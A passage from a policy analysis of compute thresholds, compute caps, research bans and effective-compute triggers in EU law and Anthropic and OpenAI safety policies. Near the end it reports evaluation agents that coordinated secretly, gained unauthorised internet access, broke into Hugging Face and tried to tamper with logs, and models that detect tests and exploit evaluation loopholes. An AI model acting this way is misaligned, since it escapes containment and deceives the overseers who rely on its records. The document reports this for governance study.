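Most of the pressure in Europe has been to raise the threshold, even though efficiency gains seem to call for lowering it. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues, who studied how to define and update the threshold, recommended 10²⁶ FLOP with regular reviews. The disagreement is partly about what the threshold is for.

One possible purpose of a compute threshold is to identify the most advanced models of the day. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes updates to the threshold as serving this purpose, and estimates that a model at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros to train at the time. Because leading developers' training runs keep growing, a fixed threshold gradually covers models that are no longer close to the frontier, and raising it would exclude them.

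The other purpose of a threshold is to find every model that can do a particular kind of harm. A capability that could help someone build a weapon doesn't become safer because stronger models exist. As the compute needed for that capability falls, the threshold has to fall too, and it will then cover more developers each year.

If the threshold were raised to 10²⁶ FLOP, for example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would no longer meet the presumption. That makes sense if regulators want to cover only the most advanced models of 2026. But if they had judged its capabilities dangerous in 2025, other companies' use of more compute would be no reason to stop checking such models. The free availability of weights for equally capable models might be a reason, because extra duties on one more model would then achieve little.

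A single compute threshold can't serve both purposes for long. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page, which gives part of the Act's stated reasoning, calls for benchmarks and other indicators of capability to supplement the threshold. The Commission could therefore raise the threshold and use capability tests to catch efficient models below it, but this would work only if someone ran the tests on those models.

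### Compute as a first filter

The AI researcher Sara Hooker argues that fixed thresholds are short-sighted. In Ansari's account, she says training compute has no stable relationship with risk. Better methods can make a small model dangerous, and people can get better performance from a model after training.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend thresholds as a first filter. Before a training run ends, a developer can estimate how much compute it will use, whereas capability tests require a model to test. Regulators can use compute to choose which models to examine more closely, then base stricter decisions on what they find. On this view, a threshold can be useful even if compute is a poor way to rank models by risk, as long as few dangerous models fall below it.

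Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 is the more capable model. This supports Hooker's claim that compute is a poor guide to which of two models is more dangerous. It is weaker evidence against a filter at 10²⁵ FLOP, because both models almost certainly exceed that amount. A threshold set between the two models' training compute would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, and raising the threshold above 10²⁵ FLOP makes such a result more likely.

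DeepSeek-V3.2 is a harder case for defenders of compute thresholds. It scored higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Epoch AI's capabilities index, but its recorded training compute was less than half the European threshold. The threshold would therefore select Sonnet and miss the more capable model.

The AI Act has a remedy for each kind of mistake, but a strong model below the threshold is harder to catch than a weak one above it. Developers have good reason to show the Commission that a model above the threshold is weak, but no similar reason to report a strong model below it. The Commission or its scientific panel first has to notice the strong model, and by then its weights may already be public.

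### Capability that the training count misses

Ansari's *Beyond Training* surveyed regimes in the EU, the US and the UK, none of which attaches duties to the compute used to run a model. Ansari illustrates the gap with a hypothetical capability that would need 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answered immediately, but might need only 10²⁴ if the model could make repeated attempts or reason for longer. The reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 showed the same kind of trade-off between training and inference compute on a smaller scale.

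Running a model for longer also takes more compute. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) notes that if a dangerous task requires a very large amount of compute when the model is run, only large clusters could perform it, and governments might already be monitoring those. This protection is weaker when someone needs only one successful answer.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute, for a gain of around tenfold on some tests. A company could therefore make a similar improvement to an open-weight model and stay below the one-third threshold. The original developer would still have duties for its own version.

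Ansari accepts compute as a pre-screen and proposes separate rules for deployed models. Those rules would address the gap directly, but monitoring deployed models would intrude much further on users' privacy than monitoring training, because training involves a few long jobs by identifiable customers, while a popular model answers huge numbers of short requests. Most such monitoring would also miss people who run open-weight models on their own hardware.

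Regulators also depend on developers to report their compute honestly. In his April 2026 paper, Ansari found no independent technical system for checking these figures in the EU, the US or the UK. When a data centre cooperates, software can recognise AI training from signals such as power use with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who deliberately disguise their training. Chips with secure built-in meters could take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely. If efficiency grew threefold a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability would fall about 420-fold over the shortest of those schedules, 5.5 years.

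### Revenue instead of compute

A revenue threshold doesn't become less effective as algorithms improve, and a company's accounts are easier to check than its training records. A revenue threshold also spares small developers the cost of duties designed for large companies. For example, a university team that used a small training run to match the performance of a three-year-old commercial model would stay exempt.

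Revenue is a poor measure of what a model can do. A new company with billions in investment and no sales could train the most capable model in the world and fall below a revenue threshold. A public laboratory, or a small developer that had distilled a dangerous model, could also fall below it. A test based on total research spending would count experiments and synthetic data, and would cover the well-funded new company, but would still miss the small developer.

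California requires a risk plan only from developers that exceed both a revenue threshold and a compute threshold. The revenue threshold therefore can't make up for a compute threshold that has become too high. A company with $10 billion in revenue whose best model took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train would fall outside the law, however capable the model was.

### Whether compute caps would slow algorithmic progress

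Laws so far impose duties on developers of large training runs but do not forbid the runs. Some researchers have proposed caps, which would forbid runs above a limit or restrict the hardware a developer may use. A cap could stay effective longer than a reporting threshold if it also slowed research into training efficiency, because that research requires compute for experiments.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this idea on 36 past pre-training innovations used in two open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he added up the compute for the experiments reported in the original paper and recorded the speed of the hardware. He then counted how many innovations would have fitted under different caps.

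The experiments were often small. A TFLOP/s is a trillion operations a second, and one Nvidia H100 chip provides about 1,000:

| Innovation | Total FLOP | Hardware, TFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| RMSNorm, a normalisation method (2019) | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 149 |
| ZeRO, a way to spread training across chips (2020) | negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |

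A quarter of the innovations needed almost no total compute. Many of these were faster ways to do the same calculation, so their inventors could check the result without training a whole model. Testing these methods at scale still took a lot of hardware, so a cap on hardware would have affected them more than a cap on total operations.

Two very strict caps, one equal to GPT-2's training compute (about 10²¹ FLOP) and one of eight H100 chips, would each have ruled out only about half of the list. Barnett concludes that caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He concludes the same about American export controls on chips, because rival countries already have enough hardware for this kind of research.

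His method may overstate the effect of caps, because researchers under a cap could design experiments that need less compute or run the same chips for longer, and so might have found some of the excluded half anyway. It may also understate the effect, because the catalogue leaves out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, and an idea that fitted under the cap might never have become convincing without them. The catalogue also leaves out post-training and the secret methods of the leading companies.

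Compute caps may become more restrictive as algorithmic research uses more compute. Among innovations that used more than negligible compute, the amount rose 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). If the trends continue, the median such innovation in 2028 will use 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress, although they would be 10 to 100 times below what companies used to train frontier models in 2025. However, compute use may have grown partly because researchers had more compute available, not because their ideas required it.

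### The effect of scale-dependent gains

Barnett counts every innovation equally. In the retraining experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer and the corrected balance between model size and data produced most of the measured gain. A cap that blocked half the innovations could therefore have blocked much more or much less than half the progress.

A cap can reduce the benefit of an invention without preventing its discovery. The Transformer's inventors used only 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, well below the strict cap on total operations, but most of its advantage appeared later, in much larger runs. Based on the exponents from those experiments, limiting training to 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 10²⁶ would cut the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design to about a sixth.

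Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, adds that researchers need large experiments to find out which ideas keep working at scale. Industry researchers say that many ideas look good in small tests and then disappoint. If large tests are essential, secret research needs more chips and is easier to detect, but this advantage for detection largely disappears if researchers can predict large-scale results from small models.

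The strongest case for caps is therefore that they would slow progress at large scale. They would do less to stop people with a few chips from making small models more efficient, and those people can eventually reach a dangerous capability as the compute it requires falls.

### Lowering the cap every year

Barnett's *The Closing Window* describes a much stricter system, based on an international agreement that he, Scher and others at MIRI have proposed. Governments would ban training above a compute limit and move all but small groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would track new chips from the factory and let other countries verify compliance. People could keep using existing models that were not catastrophically dangerous.

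As training becomes more efficient, a permitted run in a monitored data centre could eventually produce a dangerous model, so governments would have to lower the limit. Small groups of unmonitored chips could eventually produce one too. Barnett cites estimates that efficiency improves by a factor of 3 to 60 a year, and the limit would have to fall just as quickly to keep pace.

At its full theoretical speed, one H100 chip performs about 3 × 10²² operations in a year. Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP today. By a rough calculation, if efficiency improves threefold a year, then in about 7 years a single H100 could train a model with that capability in one year. The wait falls to 3.5 years if efficiency improves tenfold a year, and to 2 years if it improves 60-fold. Real chips run below their theoretical speed, and efficiency gains might slow long before then, but relying on a compute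 limit alone would eventually require controlling individual chips.

Developers could also spread one training run across many small sites, each within the limit. To counter this, Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the permitted cluster size or using intelligence work. Each of these measures makes the system more intrusive.

### Restricting research

For these reasons, both MIRI papers propose limits on research itself. Barnett thinks governments would need some limits of this kind to hold back AI for more than a few months. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can withdraw a method once it is widely known.

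Scher lists 28 mechanisms for checking that countries are obeying a ban on research, without specifying which research they should ban. Some are meant to uncover secret projects, for example through protected channels for whistleblowers, intelligence work and interviews with researchers. Others, such as resident auditors and automated code reviews, apply to known AI companies. A third group would monitor how organisations use their declared chips, and the last would stop algorithms, data and research-capable AI systems from spreading.

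Many of these mechanisms have precedents. American nuclear power plants have had full-time government inspectors since 1978, and the Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections at short notice, though no country has yet requested one. Polygraph tests, which are also on the list, have not proved reliable for screening. Scher describes some of the mechanisms as not ready to use and others as possibly undesirable.

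The number of people to monitor is probably manageable, since Scher estimates that there are tens of thousands of relevant researchers. Scher guesses that a criminal ban would reduce effort on frontier research to 1% to 10% of its previous level. In the simple growth model of the previous section, cutting research effort to a tenth would at first cut the growth rate of efficiency to a tenth too. Efficiency that had been tripling each year would then grow by about 12% a year, and at that rate a tenfold reduction in the compute needed would take about 21 years instead of 2. If Scher's guess about effort is right, even a partly successful ban could keep a compute limit effective for much longer.

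If AI models can do the research, a ban that depends on watching human experts would be much less effective, because copying a model is far easier than recruiting a team. Scher notes that monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, but small copies on home computers would be very hard to find.

### Objections to caps and research limits

Enforcement is the most immediate difficulty. About half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed no more than eight H100 GPUs, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. Governments may also refuse inspections at military sites, where a secret programme would be most likely. A country that obeyed the rules would then have to trust rivals whose compliance it couldn't check.

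The economic cost depends heavily on how well monitoring works. If inspectors can distinguish training from ordinary use, companies can keep selling access to existing models. If they can't, Barnett suggests as a last resort that states switch off their chips and let rivals inspect them. The shutdown would also end the benefits of existing AI. Political support would be hard to maintain as more people and businesses came to depend on AI.

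Limits on research would also affect work that poses little danger. For example, a ban on methods that improve general models could block one that also improves medical models. Barnett wants narrow restrictions and accepts that they would delay benefits as well as risks. Neither he nor Scher defines the forbidden research precisely, so nobody can yet estimate how much useful work a ban would block.

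Whether caps are justified despite these drawbacks depends mainly on how likely catastrophic harm is, which cannot be determined from measurements of efficiency. Barnett argues for acting early because governments may not recognise the point at which restraint becomes impossible. His immediate recommendations are milder than a halt and include tracking chips, developing ways to monitor them and requiring companies to report capabilities. Critics of caps could support some of these measures, since regulators also need better information to decide when an existing threshold has stopped working.

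## Using measured efficiency and capability to trigger safety decisions

Legal thresholds are based only on training compute, but AI companies have tried to account for efficiency too. In 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a policy on when to test models for dangerous capabilities and what precautions to take if the tests find any. Early versions of both policies set the timing of new tests by effective compute.

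### Which decisions depend on the rate

A company deciding whether to release a finished model needs to know what that model can do. If the model can break into well-defended computer systems by itself, the company has to restrict it whether efficiency has been improving 3-fold or 60-fold a year. The rate of improvement matters more for precautions that take months to prepare, because the company has to start them before it has a model to test.

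Suppose a company expects a dangerous capability to appear once effective compute has grown 10-fold, and it needs 9 months to secure its model weights against theft. If compute grows 5-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and the capability appears after about 10 months. If efficiency instead grows 10-fold a year, the capability appears after about 7 months, before the security is ready.

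The estimate of how much more effective compute the capability requires matters at least as much. If the capability requires a 30-fold increase, it will take about 15 months to appear at the slower rate. A threefold error in this estimate moves the date by five months, while the disagreement about efficiency moves it by three. A company in this position would gain more from learning how the dangerous capability grows with effective compute than from a better estimate of the yearly rate.

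The rate of algorithmic progress also affects how long a test result remains valid, since better post-training can make a safe model dangerous. Anthropic (2023) allowed for this by applying its stricter safeguards to any model that could gain certain dangerous capabilities through extra post-training worth less than 1% of the total training cost. Its 2024 policy left a margin for techniques that might become widely available in the months after a test, in case someone stole the model or a customer modified it. The company acknowledged that this margin was very difficult to estimate.

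How quickly competitors catch up affects how long one company's restrictions remain useful. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such releases would come sooner if competitors caught up faster. Before adjusting its requirements, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Anthropic's 2023 policy, by contrast, left other companies' models out of its risk comparison to avoid a race to the bottom.

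### Effective compute as a timer for tests

At the time of the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Anthropic described its policy as testing "at regular intervals along the compute scaling curve". The policy defined scaling to include better algorithms as well as more compute. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for tests as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a "major algorithmic breakthrough".

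Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) required a full assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to receive one. A model met this condition if automated tests in risky areas showed a gain equivalent to at least a fourfold increase in effective compute. It also met the condition after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and similar techniques.

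Anthropic's earlier policy included a sixfold "scaling buffer", a safety margin also measured in effective compute. The table shows how long these multiples would last if training compute grew 5-fold a year:

| Yearly efficiency gain | Growth in effective compute | Twofold trigger | Fourfold trigger | Sixfold buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 times | 5.2 months | 10.3 months | 13.4 months |
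| 3 times | 15 times | 3.1 months | 6.1 months | 7.9 months |
| 10 times | 50 times | 2.1 months | 4.3 months | 5.5 months |
| 60 times | 300 times | 1.5 months | 2.9 months | 3.8 months |

A trigger that ignored efficiency would allow much longer gaps between tests. When efficiency is included, though, raising the estimated yearly gain twentyfold, from 3-fold to 60-fold, only halves the time between tests. A company that tested every three months would therefore come close to meeting the fourfold trigger at any of the estimated rates, without measuring efficiency.

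A company applying the trigger doesn't need the yearly rate, because it only compares a new model with an earlier one. But the comparison depends on the test. Suppose a new model uses twice as much compute as its predecessor, and its new methods have a compute-equivalent gain of 1.5 on ordinary text and 5 on programming. Its effective compute has grown threefold on text and tenfold on programming, so it reaches a fourfold trigger only on programming. Anthropic sensibly chose tests in risky areas, although results can also differ between those areas.

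Anthropic used elapsed time to account for improvements in fine-tuning because it had no good way to measure their effect. Under such a rule, a developer that classed reasoning training as fine-tuning could make a gain equivalent to using about ten times the compute and wait up to six months for the next full assessment. The automated tests might detect the improvement sooner, and the executive responsible for the policy could order an assessment at any time. OpenAI's clause about breakthroughs covered such cases without requiring the company to quantify the gain, but the company still had to decide which breakthroughs were major.

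### What happened to the multiples

Anthropic's public record of changes to its policy includes a review of the first year (Anthropic, 2026). The company had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, using the extra time to get better performance out of the models. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. The change was reasonable if the shorter interval had led to worse testing, but with efficiency improving 10-fold a year, effective compute can grow about sevenfold in six months, so the fourfold trigger was still needed to catch fast improvements.

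The review also found that the evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic said its techniques couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said quantitative predictions might become necessary later. This is direct evidence that a precise multiple can imply more knowledge than anyone has, even a company with full access to its own data.

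Anthropic completely rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.0 introduced Risk Reports, which quantify the risk from all the company's deployed models, and roadmaps with detailed safety goals. The policy now also recommends safeguards for the whole industry, arranged by the capabilities that would warrant them.

OpenAI also judges models by capability, using Capabilities Reports to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold that poses risks. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* explains that the limitations of earlier models had made the company confident they were safe to deploy, but that stronger models would require more planning and coordination. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which, unlike the *Preparedness Framework*, depends on legal compute thresholds.

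### When the pace itself is the threshold

Measured progress has also become part of how these policies define capability thresholds. Anthropic's 2024 policy listed the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" among the capabilities requiring stronger safeguards. To judge whether a model had this ability, the company would need to know both the normal rate and the new one, so a better measurement of algorithmic progress could change its decision about safeguards.

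Version 3.0 described the threshold as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. This could mean doubling either the pace at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. In April 2026, Anthropic specified that it meant the pace of capabilities. If it had meant productivity, the threshold might already have been crossed, since the median researcher in the company's March survey reported producing about four times as much with AI. By Anthropic's reading, METR's October estimate of roughly double the old pace was borderline.

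Anthropic writes this definition, holds most of the data and makes the first judgement. Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request an external review of Risk Reports, and the reviewers have needed its approval. This makes it harder for Anthropic to choose a convenient measure, but outsiders still depend on the data the company provides.

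OpenAI's 2023 framework contained a narrower test, which rated a model Critical for autonomy if it could do AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding and validating a method that doubled compute efficiency. Engineers could check the efficiency gain by retraining models with and without the method, without needing to know how fast the whole field was advancing. They would still have to choose the scale of the training runs.

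By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out that its models had crossed a lower threshold for AI research. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but acknowledged that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might commit sabotage, a precaution that made sense whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. The 2024 policy had a similar rule for its capability tests, under which Anthropic would treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it couldn't show that the model was far enough below it. Under such rules, uncertainty leads to more caution, but the rules become burdensome if uncertainty is so common that nearly every model triggers them.

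### Direct tests and GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity. Under the 2023 framework, for example, a model was Critical if it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in all software projects without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from only a general instruction. Evaluators can test for these abilities directly, regardless of how the developer trained the model.

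The 2023 framework also allowed OpenAI to continue developing a Critical model only if safeguards reduced the remaining risk to High, and to release it only if they reduced the risk to Medium. An effective-compute trigger could have led to tests of Astra, but it couldn't have identified cybersecurity as the problem. According to Chan and colleagues, the model still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. A single measure of overall progress wouldn't show this difference between its cybersecurity and research debugging abilities.

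The drawback of a direct test is that the model already exists. Barnett's *The Closing Window* points out that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, that training normally produces many copies of the weights, and that nobody has found a way to prove that all copies are gone. To prevent a dangerous model from existing at all, governments need a warning before its training finishes.

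Testing can also be dangerous. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to complete cyber evaluations in isolation from one another. But they coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and tried to tamper with records of their actions. Chan and colleagues propose requiring some evaluations to take place on networks with no outside connection. A company could use a forecast based on effective compute to decide when to build such a network, even if it couldn't predict exactly what the model would do there.

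Direct tests can miss capabilities too. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Evaluators may also fail to bring out everything a model can do. Anthropic's review of its first year found that some tests lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason before answering, though the company judged the risk of a large underestimate to be low.

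Estimates of effective compute and tests of dangerous capabilities are more useful together. If a model's effective compute has grown tenfold by general measures but its score on a dangerous task hasn't changed, evaluators should check whether the test is faulty or the model is performing below its ability. It's also possible that the new methods don't improve performance on that task, so the mismatch would justify more testing but wouldn't establish that the model was dangerous.

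OpenAI's 2023 framework described a hypothetical case in which the company acts on a forecast. Staff discover a much better prompting technique, and updated scaling estimates suggest that a model still in training will reach the Critical level for cybersecurity within six months. The company stops training it until safeguards are ready. OpenAI justified such forecasting on the grounds that safeguards, such as stronger security, take time to prepare. But if the forecast were wrong, the company would have halted a major training run for no reason.

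### An acceleration alarm for governments

Governments would also benefit from early warning, because they usually take longer than companies to prepare their measures. An alarm would alert them when AI capabilities started to improve unusually fast, perhaps because AI was speeding up its own development. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to prepare responses in advance and activate them as evidence emerges. These could include ways to pause particular AI research workloads in data centres, and emergency plans for job losses, international instability or loss of control over AI.

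Ho and colleagues tested a method that could detect a doubling in the pace of progress within 2 to 3 months, but with a 38% false-alarm rate. Detection took longer when only a quarter of models sped up, which may be the more realistic case if one company automates its research first. An alarm based on public scores would also go off late if that company kept its best models private.

The alarm's value depends on how a government responds to it. In the earlier example, there were about 34 false alarms and 10 real ones, or 3.4 false alarms for each real one. Acting on the alarm alone would therefore be worthwhile only if the benefit of responding to a real acceleration were more than 3.4 times the harm from responding to a false one. Asking companies for data could easily meet that condition, but halting training across the industry might not, unless the government thought the danger was very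 large.

Investigating each alarm would improve the odds. Suppose investigators confirm nine out of ten real accelerations and dismiss nine out of ten false alarms. That would leave about 9 real cases and 3 or 4 false ones, so almost three-quarters of the confirmed alarms would be real. The investigators would need better evidence than the benchmark scores that set off the alarm, such as internal data on what had changed.

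Investigations take time, however. METR worked with Anthropic's data for about two and a half months in 2026. If an acceleration took equally long to trigger an investigation, a government would have its answer about five months after the acceleration began. If compute normally grows 5-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, effective compute would grow about threefold in that time. If that pace had really doubled, effective compute would grow more than ninefold, enough to use up a sixfold buffer before the investigation ended.

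Giving evaluators permanent access would shorten the delay. Chan and colleagues suggest placing independent evaluators inside some AI companies, and compare this with the US agencies that supervise nuclear power and national banks. They think such oversight is most justified for companies whose AI systems lead in AI research, though someone would also have to define the threshold for leading.

A false alarm could delay useful products and research, including medical treatments, and lead governments to ignore later warnings. Officials could also misuse the power to respond. Chan and colleagues warn that a poorly designed mechanism could let a government slow research at every company except one it favours. A missed acceleration could be worse, because governments might lose the chance to act before AI systems became too capable to control. Both errors are part of what Bengio and colleagues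 call the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench measures that don't work and waiting can leave society exposed.

### The data that measurement would need

To tell whether algorithms have really started to improve faster, outsiders need information that companies mostly keep private:

| Data | Why it matters | Who provides it now |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for all stages of training | Separates better methods from larger training runs | Developers notify the EU when a model passes its threshold |
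| Dated scores for unreleased models on unchanged tests | Shows a speed-up before models reach the public | Anthropic gave METR access in 2026 |
| Share of research done by AI | Helps identify the cause of a speed-up | Some companies, voluntarily |
| Research spending on staff, experiments and running AI | Improves estimates of the returns to research | Companies hold it, with no standard way to report it |

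A notification that a model has passed a threshold supplies very little of the first item. An analyst also needs to know how much compute was used, including any used to generate training data, for smaller models as well as those above the threshold. If smaller models are left out, the most efficient models are the most likely to be missing from the data.

Chan and colleagues find that mandatory reporting requirements under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify which indicators to report. Voluntary disclosures are incomplete and hard to compare. Anthropic publishes the share of its research that Claude leads, while Google has stated that AI is used "to different degrees depending on the task" in almost all work involving code and research ideas, which is too vague to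 calculate a trend from.

They propose giving governments and independent auditors standard reports on algorithmic efficiency, the share of research contributions made by AI, and incidents involving internal systems. Barnett would add whistleblower protection and reports on companies' stocks of AI hardware. Auditors could receive details that would be risky to publish, such as the methods behind a large efficiency gain.

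If a company reports only that its effective compute has grown 3.8-fold, it has already chosen the test, the reference method and the scale, and another reasonable choice might have put the figure above a fourfold trigger. Even an honest company's interests can influence these choices. If the company instead gives auditors the compute and scores for each model, they can calculate the multiple in several ways and see whether the decision depends on the method.

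Barnett favors acting early partly because better data might still fail to produce a clear signal in time. He adds that benchmark results are hard to translate into a level of risk. Chan and colleagues also want urgent preparation, but they put more weight on evidence that could show whether an acceleration is likely and when it begins. The two approaches conflict less over easy, reversible steps such as reporting and monitoring, which would be useful under either view, than over measures such as limiting the supply of chips to small buyers. Barnett recommends such limits now, and they would be a burden even if no acceleration came.
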